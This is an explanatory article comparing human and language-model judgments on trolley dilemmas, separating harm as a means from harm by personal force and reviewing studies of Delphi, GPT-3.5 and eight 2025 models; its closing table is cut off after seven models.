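# Testing whether language models judge harm as a means, and harm by personal force, as worse

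## The two distinctions and the dilemmas that separate them

The trolley problem is a family of hypothetical dilemmas in which a person can save several lives by doing something that kills someone else. Philosophers have debated these dilemmas since the late 1960s to work out when it is wrong to cause one death to prevent five. Psychologists later used them to study human moral judgment in experiments, and researchers now present the same dilemmas to language models.

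Most of the argument depends on two of the stories. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, there is no side track. The bystander is standing on a bridge over the track, behind a heavy man. Pushing the man off the bridge would kill him, but his body would stop the trolley and save the five people.

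Both acts lead to one death instead of five. Anyone who judged acts purely by how many people survive would have to judge these two alike, yet most people accept the diversion and reject the push. The push may seem worse because the bystander on the bridge needs the man's body to stop the trolley. Another possible explanation is that this bystander kills the man by muscular force, while the bystander at the switch only moves a lever. Telling these two explanations apart requires careful definitions and a few more dilemmas.

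### Means and side effects

Harm to a person is a means if the agent's plan needs it in order to succeed, and a side effect if the agent foresees it but the plan does not need it. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, draw this difference as two causal diagrams. In one, the act causes the harm, and the harm causes the good result. In the other, the act causes both the harm and the good result, and the good result does not depend on the harm.

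A quick test from Thomson (1985), *The Trolley Problem*, is whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. In the switch case, the agent could, because the trolley would go down an empty side track and nobody would die. In the footbridge case, there would be nobody to push, and the trolley would kill the five.

Foot (1967) had already made much the same point in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In one case, the driver of a runaway tram steers towards one man instead of five. If that man finds a foothold in the tunnel wall and survives, the driver does not climb down and kill him. But if a judge tries to calm a mob by hanging an innocent man and the hanging fails, the judge has to find another way to kill him.

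A plan can need the person, however, without needing the person's death. The bystander on the bridge needs only something heavy to collide with the trolley, and if the man survived the collision, the five would be just as safe. The bystander might therefore claim that the death was only a side effect. Foot mocked this kind of claim with an example in which a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising, and the cavers protest that they never wanted to kill him with their dynamite, only to blow him into small pieces. But she granted that supporters of the distinction have trouble saying how close a harm must be to what the agent aims at before it counts as part of the aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* calls this the problem of closeness and reports no clear solution. For an experiment, it is probably sensible to treat the collision itself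 as the harm and ask whether the plan needs it.

It is also safer to classify the harm from the plot than to ask respondents what the agent intended. Joshua Knobe, whose research the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, found that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. A respondent who thinks the push was wrong may call the death intended for that reason, and the classification would then depend on the judgment it is supposed to explain.

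Under the doctrine of double effect, which rests on this distinction, an agent may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means to the same good would be wrong. The doctrine is usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that killing an attacker can be lawful if the defender intends to save their own life and uses no more violence than necessary. Foot took the doctrine seriously and used the runaway tram to show its appeal, but she preferred the explanation that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few as he can. Thomson replied with a case in which a bystander makes the decision. The bystander would injure nobody by standing still, but Thomson thought he may turn the trolley anyway, a view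 she gave up in 2008. Her account at the time appealed to rights rather than double effect. She argued that shoving a man off a bridge infringes a right of his even if he lands unhurt, while turning a trolley onto another track infringes nobody's rights.

People can distinguish killing as a means from killing as a side effect and still condemn both. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) describes a driver who can stop the trolley only by setting off a bomb, a piece of which will kill someone nearby. The plan does not depend on that death, but Kamm still thinks setting off the bomb is impermissible. A respondent therefore shows the distinction by judging the same death worse when the plan depends on it, with as little else changed as possible.

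### Personal force

The second distinction comes from psychology. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) introduced the term "personal force". An agent uses personal force when the force that acts directly on the victim comes from the agent's own muscles, either by hand or through a rigid object such as a pole. Shooting someone does not count, because an explosion drives the bullet. Nor does pulling a lever that drops a weight on someone, because gravity supplies the force. Every deliberate act takes some muscle, even throwing a switch, so the distinction depends on what kind of force reaches the victim.

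Pushing a man by hand also involves touching him and standing next to him, and an earlier study had identified physical contact as the factor that mattered. Greene and colleagues separated these factors with four versions of the footbridge case. In the first, an agent named Joe pushes a workman off the bridge with his hands. In the second, he uses a pole, which applies force at close range without contact. In the third, he stands beside the workman and throws a switch that opens a trapdoor under him, so Joe is close but uses no personal force. In the fourth, the switch is some distance away. Comparing the hands and pole versions shows the effect of contact, comparing the pole and nearby switch shows the effect of force, and comparing the two switch versions shows the effect of distance. Both trapdoor versions are cases of remote push, since a switch drops the victim and nobody pushes him.

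The wording also rules out the obvious alternatives. Joe is too light to stop the trolley with his own body, and there is no time to take off the backpack that makes the workman heavy enough to stop it. Without these clauses, a respondent could answer the wrong question, whether Joe should jump himself.

The definition of personal force doesn't settle every case. Greene and colleagues leave open whether throwing or pulling someone is equivalent to pushing them. Thomson has a variant in which the bystander wobbles a low handrail until the man leaning on it topples over, which she thinks is no better than shoving him. It is unclear whether this counts as personal force, because the bystander's muscles move the rail and the rail unbalances the man, but gravity then makes him fall. A test item like this would be hard to score, and there are plenty of clearer ones.

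Whether personal force matters morally is a separate question from whether people respond to it. Kamm rejects the proposal that only an "up close and personal" push is wrong, because toppling the man with a push-button device seems to her as impermissible as killing a healthy patient for his organs. Greene and colleagues call the idea of personal force as a moral principle "normatively ugly". This is a good reason to find out which of the two distinctions a language model draws. Judging harm as a means to be worse is at least in line with a principle that many philosophers have defended, but a model that judges pushing to be worse may only be reproducing a human habit that Greene and colleagues, who discovered it, find hard to justify.

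### Crossing the two

A victim can be a means or a side effect, and the agent can use personal force or not. That makes four combinations.

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm as a side effect** | Switch case | Collision case |
| **Harm as a means** | Loop case (disputed), remote push | Footbridge case, by hand or with a pole |

In the collision case, the least familiar of these, Greene and colleagues put a man on a high, narrow footbridge between Joe and the switch that will divert the trolley. To reach the switch in time, Joe must run across the bridge, and he will knock the man off to his death. Joe uses personal force, but he doesn't harm the man as a means, because he could reach the switch more easily if the man weren't there.

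In the loop case, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one person standing on that track. Without that person, the trolley would come round and kill the five, so the victim is a means by Thomson's test, even though the bystander only touches a switch. In a variant called loop weight, a heavy weight lies on the side track behind the victim. The victim still dies, but the weight would stop the trolley anyway, so the harm is a side effect. The two cases are close to a matched pair, meaning two versions of a dilemma that differ only in the feature under test.

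The switch and footbridge cases differ in both row and column. If a respondent rates the footbridge lower, we can't tell from that comparison alone whether they are reacting to the use of the victim or to the push. Isolating means requires two cases in the same column, such as switch and loop, and isolating force requires two in the same row, such as remote push and footbridge. The two features may also interact, so that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. For example, force might matter only when the victim is a means. Checking this requires a case in every cell, so the story about the man on the narrow bridge is useful despite being odd.

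Cases in the same cell can still differ in other ways. The loop case diverts the trolley toward the victim, while the remote push drops the victim onto the tracks. Greene and colleagues suspect that respondents treat the drop as an additional intentional harm, so it may explain part of any gap in judgments between the switch and remote push cases.

In another of their stories, obstacle push, the classification depends on which test is used. The man is again between Joe and the switch, but this time Joe has to shove him out of the way deliberately. Greene and colleagues class this as harm as a means because the shove is a distinct movement that Joe must make to reach his goal. By the vanishing test, the harm is a side effect, since Joe would have been better off without the man. They concede that the pushing is necessary and the harm, strictly speaking, is not, but they point out that someone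 could raise a parallel doubt about the footbridge case. The parallel seems imperfect, because only the footbridge plan fails without the man.

(Correction to the last sentence, which has stray words in it: it should read "The parallel seems imperfect: the footbridge plan fails without the man, and the obstacle plan does not.")

Another of their dilemmas has the same structure. An agent must lighten a speedboat to rescue five drowning swimmers, and does so by putting a passenger overboard. The boat would also be light enough if the passenger vanished, so a study that counts such victims as means is measuring something broader than the use of a person.

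### The dispute over the loop

Thomson introduced the loop case to challenge the idea that using people explains the trolley verdicts. In her version, the two tracks join to form a loop. The five are thin, but together their bodies would stop the trolley before it reached the one, and the one is fat enough to stop it alone. She noticed that some people feel more uneasy about turning the trolley here than in the plain switch case, but she could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. She therefore concluded that the bystander may turn it. Yet this bystander needs the one person just as much as a surgeon needs the healthy patient whose organs will save five others. If the bystander may proceed and the surgeon may not, using someone cannot explain the difference. Thomson accepts that the loop victim is a means, but denies that this settles whether the act is wrong.

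Kamm agrees that the hit is causally necessary, but she distinguishes turning the trolley *because* it will hit the one from turning it *in order that* it hit the one. Turning the trolley removes the threat that the five already faced, so they are safe apart from any new danger that the turning creates. The trolley's return round the loop is such a danger, and the collision eliminates it. The bystander would not turn the trolley unless it were going to hit someone, but does not turn it for that purpose. Kamm would, however, forbid an extra push that the trolley did not need to get away from the five and that served only to make it reach the one.

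She tests the idea on a case in which a deadly tractor is also heading toward the five and will stop only if the diverted trolley hits the one. The collision removes a danger that existed all along, and she suggests that turning the trolley may be wrong. She admits that the principle behind these verdicts has problems with other cases.

Kamm's argument looks weaker for the loop that Greene and colleagues used, in which the side track rejoins the main track before reaching the five people. That trolley is on a detour towards the same people, so its arrival is harder to call a new threat. Either way, the loop belongs in the means row if the row is about causes, but its place is debatable if the row is about what the agent intends. A respondent who rates the loop and the switch alike may give no weight to whether harm is a means, or may see the loop roughly as Kamm does. This doubt applies less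 to the remote push, because the only reason to drop the man is to put him in front of the trolley.

### What counts as a model's judgment

A language model may give different answers to the same question because it generates words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. To account for this variation, Fränken and colleagues treated two models from 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, as "simulated participants". They set the temperature to 1, collected 20 replies per prompt from GPT-4 and five from Claude, and averaged the ratings.

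A model's permissibility judgment is the share of runs in which it answers that an act is morally allowed, or its average rating of the act. A model judges the footbridge case worse than the switch case if its answers over repeated runs are less favourable to the push than to throwing the switch. This definition leaves open whether the model feels revulsion or has intentions of its own. The intention ratings that Fränken and colleagues collected were about the character in the story.

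## What human respondents do and how large each effect is

Most people allow the bystander to throw the switch and forbid the push, by a very wide margin. This is the easiest human result to look for in a language model, but it combines several effects. Experiments that change fewer features at a time find much smaller differences, and their results conflict on whether harm as a means makes any difference without personal force.

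### The gap between switch and footbridge

For *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) collected answers from about 5,000 visitors to a Harvard website, who came from 120 countries but mostly from English-speaking ones. Each visitor read three dilemmas and a control story, and said whether the act in each was morally permissible. The agent is a train passenger called Denise in the switch case and a bystander called Frank in the footbridge case.

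Of those who read about Denise, 89% said it was permissible for her to turn the train, while only 11% of those who read about Frank said the same of the shove. This comparison covers 2,646 people and uses only the first story each person read, so an earlier dilemma could not have affected the answer. Hauser and colleagues also excluded the 2.7% of people who failed the control by accepting a death that the agent could have avoided without harming anyone.

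The study measures the size of the gap with a statistic called *w*. For a yes-or-no question put to two groups, *w* is √(χ²/N), where N is the total number of respondents. It is 0 if both groups approve at the same rate and 1 if everyone in one group approves and nobody in the other does. For Denise and Frank, *w* is 0.78, and by convention 0.5 or more counts as large.

The result has replicated well. Many Labs 2, a later project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many laboratories, made this comparison with 6,842 participants, and 17% allowed the push. Hauser and colleagues also found the gap in all 36 subgroups that had enough people to test, defined by nationality, ethnicity, religion, education, age, gender and exposure to moral philosophy.

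None of this explains why people reject the shove, but Hauser and colleagues list three differences between the stories that could. Frank uses the man as a means, touches him, and creates a new threat to him, whereas Denise only redirects an existing threat.

### Personal force when the harm is always a means

The plan is the same in all four footbridge versions described earlier (hands, pole, nearby switch and distant switch), because the workman's body has to stop the trolley in each. Greene and colleagues recruited people in public places in New York City and Boston and paid them $3 each. Each person read one version, and between 72 and 160 people read each version. They answered yes or no to whether it was "morally acceptable" for Joe to do it, and also rated the act on a nine-point scale, where higher numbers meant more acceptable. The paper reports the average ratings but not the percentages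 who said yes. Its main results also held for the yes-or-no answers wherever Greene and colleagues collected them.

| Version of the footbridge case | Average rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|
| Joe pushes with his hands | 3.89 |
| Joe pushes with a pole | 4.15 |
| Joe opens the trapdoor with a switch beside the victim | 5.14 |
| Joe opens the trapdoor with a switch some distance away | 5.02 |

Personal force, the difference between the nearby switch and the pole, lowered ratings by about one point, or 0.40 standard deviations (*d* = 0.40). Neither touching the victim nor standing next to him made a significant difference.

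*The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) tested three principles: that harm by action is worse than harm by omission, harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect, and harm by physical contact worse than harm without it. Its respondents worked through 32 scenarios in two blocks. Their average age was 37, and a quarter had some formal education in moral philosophy. The study reported an effect of contact, but in most stories an agent who touches the victim is also pushing him. When Greene and colleagues separated the two with a pole, the effect depended on pushing rather than touching. They found the same with the speedboat dilemma, where pushing the passenger with an oar seemed about as bad as pushing by hand.

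Distance may still matter, despite the null result. *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports a newer study in which people were less willing to sacrifice someone when they felt physically closer to that person. Greene and colleagues had instead varied how far Joe stood from the victim and asked whether Joe's act was acceptable. Both findings could be true, and a test of models should probably hold distance constant in either case.

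Some respondents may also doubt that a body would stop a trolley, even when told that it would. Greene and colleagues excluded people who said they could not suspend disbelief, then asked the rest how likely Joe's plan was to work out as described, or to turn out better or worse. People who expected a worse outcome gave lower ratings. Greene and colleagues note that these expectations could be rationalizations after the fact, but the force effect remained after adjusting for them. A researcher could easily ask a model the same follow-up question.

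### Harm as a means when nobody pushes

The effect of using harm as a means is harder to estimate. Hauser and colleagues tested it by comparing the loop case, in which Ned needs the victim's body to stop the train, with the loop weight case, in which Oscar does not.

Of the people who read about Ned, 56% thought it permissible for him to turn the train, compared with 72% for Oscar. With 2,612 respondents, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is only 16 percentage points (*w* = 0.17), while the difference between Denise and Frank was 78 points (*w* = 0.78). More than half of the people who read about Ned thought it permissible to kill someone as a means when the agent did it by turning a train.

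The difference nearly disappears when one person sees both stories. Only 5.8% of people who judged Ned and Oscar in one session judged them differently, presumably because the stories look so alike that people repeat their answer. Hauser and colleagues later wrote to people who had seen only one of the stories and had either forbidden Ned's act or allowed Oscar's. About 20 weeks after the first story, 207 of them judged the other one. Across the two judgments, 33% forbade Ned's act and allowed Oscar's. That percentage shouldn't be used as a population estimate, because everyone in the group had already given one of the two expected answers. The results do suggest that a model should see each story in a separate conversation if its answers will be compared with the 16-point gap.

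The gap was wider among people who had studied moral philosophy, at 25 points (53% allowed Ned's act and 78% allowed Oscar's) compared with 13 points for everyone else. Hauser and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups, but their test relied on people who had judged both stories in one session, and hardly any of those people judged the two acts differently. Language models learn from text that includes a good deal of moral philosophy, so it may be fairer to compare them with people who have studied it.

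Greene and colleagues did not find the effect when they ran their own loop and loop weight stories. Average ratings were 5.89 for loop, the means version, and 5.85 for loop weight. They attribute the earlier result to wording, following a suggestion by the psychologists Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich, who had also found no difference. Ned's story called the victim a "heavy object", while Oscar's story called the victim a man and the heavy object was a separate thing. People may have disliked the description of a human being as an object, whatever his role in the plan.

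This objection is plausible, and it is a reminder that a small slip can spoil a matched pair. But the failure to find an effect is weaker evidence than it may appear. Greene and colleagues claim 97% power to detect a small effect of *d* = 0.2, but according to a footnote, they would have counted any result in the predicted direction with *p* below 0.95, an extraordinarily loose standard. With 152 people reading the loop and 74 reading loop weight, an ordinary significance test would detect an effect of that size only about 30% of the time. A rough calculation from the printed averages and standard deviations allows for a means effect of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation, so their data count against a large effect but cannot rule out a small one.

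S. Matthew Liao and colleagues reported in 2012 that the order of the stories also affects verdicts on the loop, with people approving more readily just after reading the ordinary switch case than just after reading a push. Intuitions about the loop could therefore be too unstable to support a philosophical argument. Order is less of a problem for estimating the size of the means effect, because Hauser and colleagues used only first answers and Greene and colleagues gave each person a single dilemma.

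Most of the evidence now suggests that people judge harm as a means slightly worse than harm as a side effect. Adam Feltz and Joshua May reached roughly this view in their 2017 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier experiments, and found that the difference depended heavily on whether the agent harmed the victim through personal contact. Fiery Cushman, who worked on both the Hauser and the Greene studies, has called this double-effect pattern very small. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, also accepts that using harm as a means has a relatively weak effect on people's judgments even without personal force.

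### Force matters when the harm is a means

Greene and colleagues crossed the two features by adding the collision case and obstacle push to the loop pair. In both added cases, Joe knocks a man off a bridge on his way to a switch, but he shoves him deliberately only in obstacle push. Each respondent again read one story.

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm as a side effect** | Loop weight: 5.85 | Collision: 6.25 |
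| **Harm as a means** | Loop: 5.89 | Obstacle push: 4.98 |

Adding force when the harm is a side effect raises the average rating by 0.40 points, which is not statistically significant. Adding force when the harm is a means lowers it by 0.91 points. The interaction, which is the difference between these two changes, is about 1.3 points and is significant (*p* = 0.006). Obstacle push differs from the other three stories, which do not differ reliably from one another.

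The paper reports no overall effect of personal force in this experiment, but the test statistic (*F* = 4.85) and *p*-value (0.29) it gives cannot both be right. The averages in the table fit the *p*-value, so the error is almost certainly in the *F*, and the conclusion is unaffected.

The bottom right cell is a bigger worry, because the victim in obstacle push is a means only on a broad reading of the term. On a strict reading, the experiment compares a deliberate shove with a collision that Joe foresees. The footbridge push, which plainly uses the victim, scored 3.89 in the separate experiment described above, about a point lower than obstacle push. Greene and colleagues suggest that obstacle push scored higher because Joe isn't using the victim.

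They checked the interaction in a wider set of stories by recoding 19 dilemmas from the study by Cushman and colleagues. Respondents in that study used a seven-point scale on which 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory.

| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm as a side effect** | 4.25 | 4.53 |
| **Harm as a means** | 3.58 | 2.92 |

Force again lowers the rating only when the harm is a means. This time, however, harm as a means also gets a lower rating without force, by about 0.7 points, and the difference grows to 1.6 points with force. This is better evidence than the single loop pair for an effect of means alone, because it does not depend on the layout of one track or the phrase "heavy object". But the analysis treats each dilemma as one observation, and only three dilemmas combine means with force, so one unusual dilemma could shift their average quite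 a lot.

In both experiments, personal force lowers an act's rating only slightly when the victim's death is a side effect. When nobody pushes, the experiments give conflicting results on whether harming the victim as a means lowers the rating. A model could therefore rate the loop and loop weight cases the same and still closely resemble people.

### Acting on the threat or on the victim

Waldmann and Dieterich suggested instead that the trolley verdicts depend on where the agent intervenes. The bystander at the switch redirects the trolley, while the one on the footbridge moves the victim into its path, and people may simply find it worse to act on the victim than on the threat. The loop case is the best test between this idea and the means account, because the loop victim is a means but the bystander changes only the trolley's route. If Waldmann and Dieterich are right, people should find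 the loop about as acceptable as loop weight, which is what Greene and colleagues found.

Their ratings also support the idea. The loop scored 5.89, while the trapdoor cases, which belong in the same cell, scored 5.14 and 5.02. The difference is nearly as large as the effect of personal force, although it comes from comparing separate experiments. Greene acknowledges that his two-factor theory cannot explain it. Waldmann and Dieterich's account can, because a trapdoor moves the man and the loop moves the trolley. Greene and colleagues guess that people count the drop as an extra intentional harm, which is fairly close to that explanation.

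The explanation cannot replace personal force, however, because Joe acts on the victim whether he uses a pole or a nearby switch, and people still rate the pole a point lower. The collision case is also hard for it to explain. Joe changes the victim's path by knocking him off the bridge, but people find this at least as acceptable as turning the trolley round the loop. Greene and colleagues grant that Waldmann and Dieterich could reply that only intended interventions on the victim count, and Joe doesn't intend to hit anyone. That amendment saves the theory but makes it depend partly on intention again.

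On balance, explaining the human data seems to require at least personal force, something about the agent's plan, and probably something about whether the agent moves the threat or the victim. This makes the remote push a less clean test, because a respondent may rate it below the switch case either because the man is a means or because the agent moved him.

### What holds across countries

Much of this evidence comes from English speakers, many of them American. The exceptions are two very large international projects. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published 70,000 people's verdicts on the switch, loop and footbridge cases. Discussing their paper, Daily Nous' *What Is Learned from 70,000 Responses to Trolley Scenarios?* reports that people approved most of the switch, less of the loop and least of the footbridge. It calls this order, already familiar from Western respondents, extremely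 robust across cultures. A means effect would produce the lower approval for the loop. But a loop differs from a plain side track in more than the victim's role, and the study did not include the loop weight case, so we can't tell from the ordering how large the means effect alone is.

In *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated the experiments of Greene and colleagues with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters. They measured the evidence with Bayes factors and counted any above 10 as strong. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if the effect exists as if it does not.

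The effects of personal force and intention both passed that threshold in all three clusters. Intention is the study's term for the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. Both results held under different rules for excluding participants. The effect of force therefore looks close to universal, at least among the kinds of people who take part in such studies.

The test of intention compared the ordinary switch case with the version of the footbridge case in which a nearby switch opens a trapdoor. Nobody pushes anyone in either case, but the bystander redirects a trolley in the first and drops a man in the second. A preference for acting on the threat rather than on the victim would produce the same result, so the comparison does not demonstrate a pure means effect worldwide.

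The interaction between force and intention was less consistent:

| Cluster | Bayes factor, without people who knew the trolley problem | Bayes factor, with them |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 150 billion | above 10²⁹ |
| Southern | 9.4 | 3.1 million |
| Eastern | 0.6 | 2.9 |

These figures are for the trolley stories. In the Western cluster, the evidence for the interaction is conclusive, and the interaction also appeared in a speedboat version. In the Southern cluster, the trolley result depends on which participants the analysis includes, and the speedboat results were unclear. In the Eastern cluster, the evidence was inconclusive under both of these exclusion rules and became strong only when Bago and colleagues excluded nobody.

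An inconclusive result does not show that the interaction is absent. The strict rules removed 80.6% of all participants, and the Southern cluster had 690 people for this test instead of the planned 1,800. More people in the Southern and Eastern clusters also found the stories confusing. Bago and colleagues expected stronger effects in collectivist cultures, but their planned analysis did not support this.

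They had also expected the effects to be weaker in people who already knew the trolley problem. When these people were included, the interaction stayed the same size or grew in every cluster, and it nearly doubled in the Southern cluster. Familiarity evidently does not eliminate the pattern, which is relevant to language models because their training data will have included these dilemmas many times.

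### Verdicts without reasons

People who draw these distinctions often cannot say what they are. Hauser and colleagues asked 597 people to justify allowing Denise to turn the train but forbidding Frank to shove the man. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or that added assumptions to the story, such as that a man's body could not stop a train. Only 30% of the remaining 330 people gave a sufficient justification.

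To give a "sufficient" answer, a respondent only had to name a real factual difference between the stories and say that the judgment rested on it. Someone who said that Frank's act was more personal would pass without mentioning means, so at most 30% could state the principle of double effect. Many of those who gave insufficient answers said that they had a gut feeling, or appealed to the number of lives at stake in one case and to a rule against killing in the other without noticing the conflict. Respondents who had read moral philosophy gave sufficient answers a little more often (41%) than those who had not (27%).

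Respondents had even more trouble justifying their judgments of the loop stories. Of the 23 people who judged Ned and Oscar differently and gave a usable justification, three gave a sufficient one. Similarly, Cushman and colleagues found that respondents generally appealed to the difference between action and omission, and to physical contact, but not to the difference between means and side effects.

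An explanation is therefore poor evidence of what drives a person's verdicts, and the human benchmark consists of differences between verdicts. It would be a mistake to require a model to explain the distinction before crediting it with making it. The opposite mistake is probably more tempting, which is to credit a model because it recites the doctrine of double effect fluently, even though its verdicts may follow something else.

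### The human contrasts side by side

Each arrow below points from the version without the feature to the version with it. Percentages are the share of people who allow the act, and higher ratings mean more approval. The "recoded dilemmas" are the 19 that Greene and colleagues took from Cushman and colleagues. The switch and footbridge cases also differ in whether the agent acts on the trolley or on the victim.

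| Feature added | Cases compared | Change in judgment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means alone | Loop weight → loop | 72% → 56% (*w* = 0.17) | Hauser and colleagues |
| Means alone | Loop weight → loop | 5.85 → 5.89 out of 9, not significant | Greene and colleagues |
| Means alone | Recoded dilemmas without force | 4.25 → 3.58 out of 7 | Greene and colleagues |
| Force alone, harm as a side effect | Loop weight → collision | 5.85 → 6.25 out of 9, not significant | Greene and colleagues |
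| Force alone, harm as a side effect | Recoded dilemmas | 4.25 → 4.53 out of 7, not significant | Greene and colleagues |
| Force alone, harm as a means | Trapdoor with nearby switch → pole | 5.14 → 4.15 out of 9 (*d* = 0.40) | Greene and colleagues |
| Force alone, harm as a means | Recoded dilemmas | 3.58 → 2.92 out of 7 | Greene and colleagues |
| Both together | Switch → footbridge | 89% → 11% (*w* = 0.78) | Hauser and colleagues |
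| Both together | Loop weight → obstacle push | 5.85 → 4.98 out of 9 | Greene and colleagues |
| Both together | Recoded dilemmas | 4.25 → 2.92 out of 7 | Greene and colleagues |

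## Comparing switch with footbridge

The quickest way to test a language model is to compare its answers to the switch and footbridge cases. This takes two prompts, and the human results for the pair are well established. If a model's answers permit the switch but not the push, they depend on something besides the number of deaths.

Some trolley-like questions don't distinguish between moral theories. Delphi's developers reported that the model, which judges everyday conduct, rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, point out that a utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall consequences, and a strict opponent of killing would both rank the acts that way. Each would give the same verdict on the switch as on the footbridge, so a difference between a model's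 verdicts on those two cases is more informative.

The gap doesn't reveal its own cause, however, because the stories differ in several ways at once. Suppose that approval falls by M points when the victim becomes a means, by F points when the agent uses personal force, and by a further I points when both features are present (the interaction). Let R be the effect of everything else that differs, such as whether the agent moves the trolley or the victim, or how often each story appears in the model's training text. Then:

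gap between switch and footbridge = M + F + I + R

Measuring only the gap gives one equation with four unknowns, so a gap of 60 percentage points could come entirely from M or entirely from F.

The same answer to both cases is ambiguous too. A model that forbids both acts may still treat the push as worse, and a single yes-or-no question cannot show this. Repeated runs or a rating scale can help if the answers are not all at one extreme.

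### Delphi's two verdicts

The research institute AllenAI released Delphi in October 2021, after training it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations. Users typed in a situation or a question, and Delphi returned one of three labels (good, bad or discretionary) with a short phrase. Fraser and colleagues gave it several moral questionnaires and then the trolley cases to test whether it had learned any general principles from the individual judgments.

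They expected Delphi to reject pulling the switch, because on a questionnaire about utilitarian beliefs it had not agreed with any statement that harming someone can be acceptable for the greater good. But it answered "It's ok" when they asked whether to pull the switch. When they asked whether to push the large man, it answered "It's not ok", as they had predicted.

Fraser and colleagues suggest that Delphi may have rejected the push because "push him" is more directly violent wording than "pull the switch". This would be a much shallower explanation than either of the two distinctions, since a model could react to a violent verb with a person as its object without taking into account whose body stops the trolley. In the equation above, the effect of the verb belongs in R, but it would be easy to mistake for F because stories about personal force nearly always contain such verbs.

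Delphi also tended to judge actions wrong. It judged the sacrifice wrong in all eight of the other dilemmas that Fraser and colleagues tried, in which one person again dies for the sake of the rest. It also judged 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention wrong, including a man putting ketchup on his Caesar salad. Its verdict on the push is therefore weak evidence that it objects specifically to pushing or to using people. Its answer allowing the switch is more surprising, and may have depended on the phrasing. Delphi did contradict itself when the wording changed. For example, it disagreed both that an action "can never be wrong" if it conforms to society's traditions and that such an action "may be wrong".

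### GPT-3.5 and a division by zero

In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran 14 of the Many Labs 2 studies on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, at a temperature of 1. One was Hauser and colleagues' comparison of switch and footbridge. In 1,030 runs, the model called the switch permissible 373 times (36%) and never called the push permissible.

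GPT-3.5's result is in the same direction as the human result, but Park and colleagues could not calculate the effect size they had planned. Many Labs 2 measured the human gap with an odds ratio, the odds of allowing the switch divided by the odds of allowing the push. With 71% of people allowing the switch and 17% allowing the push, that ratio was 11.54. GPT-3.5's odds of allowing the push were 0 to 1,030, so calculating its ratio would require dividing by zero.

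A common correction is to add half a run to each of the four counts. Many Labs 2 also expressed its result as a standardized difference, *d* = 1.35, which matches the usual conversion (*d* = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π). With the correction, the same conversion gives GPT-3.5 a *d* of about 3.9, nearly three times the human figure. Adding a tenth of a run instead gives about 4.8, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. In percentage points, the model's gap is smaller than the human one (36 points compared with 54). A report could therefore use the same counts to claim that GPT-3.5 drew the distinction far more sharply than people do, or less sharply, depending on the measure.

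Park and colleagues list the trolley study among those with a single condition, so GPT-3.5 apparently answered both the switch and the footbridge questions in each run. If so, it allowed the switch and forbade the push in 373 runs, and forbade both in 656. Most runs therefore did not produce the usual pair of human answers, even though average approval across all runs was higher for the switch than for the push, as it is in people.

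Park and colleagues call this kind of uniformity the "correct answer" effect, because the model replied as though a moral question had one correct answer. They applied the term when at least 99% of runs agreed, and the effect spoiled the planned analysis in six of the 14 studies. The model might have favoured an option because of its place in the list, as it had when they asked about politics. Over 99% of runs chose "strongly conservative" when that option came last, and over 99% chose "strongly liberal" when the order was reversed.

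The model's rejection of the push also held when the answers were reversed, with only seven of 1,030 runs (0.7%) allowing it. When Park and colleagues told the model to respond as a person with a random mixture of gender, age, religion, ethnicity and education, none of 982 runs allowed the push. So neither the order of the answers nor the lack of a described respondent explains the rejection. The researchers did not reverse the answers for the switch question, so its 36% figure could be less stable.

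Those seven runs also show a limitation of large samples. Zero approvals in 1,030 runs would ordinarily put the true rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, but reversing two answer options produced a rate more than twice that high. More runs give a more precise estimate for one prompt, but they don't show how much the estimate would change with another.

### Eight models from 2025

Delphi and GPT-3.5 are very different from the models people use now. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) put both cases to more recent models from eight companies. They asked each model to analyse the dilemma and then, if necessary, pressed it to choose. The reasons below are the researchers' summaries, a few words long, of each model's explanation. The last column adds a judgment about which of the two distinctions, if either, appears in each summary.

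| Model | Throw the lever? | Push the man? | Reason for the answer about pushing | Distinction named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | No | Direct intentional killing | Possibly both |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | No | Do not actively kill | Neither |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | Yes | No | Intentional killing | Possibly means |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | No | Person used as instrument | Means |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Same numerical outcome | Neither |
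| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Declined | Declined | Declined personal decision | Neither |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Yes | No | Direct killing impermissible | Possibly force |
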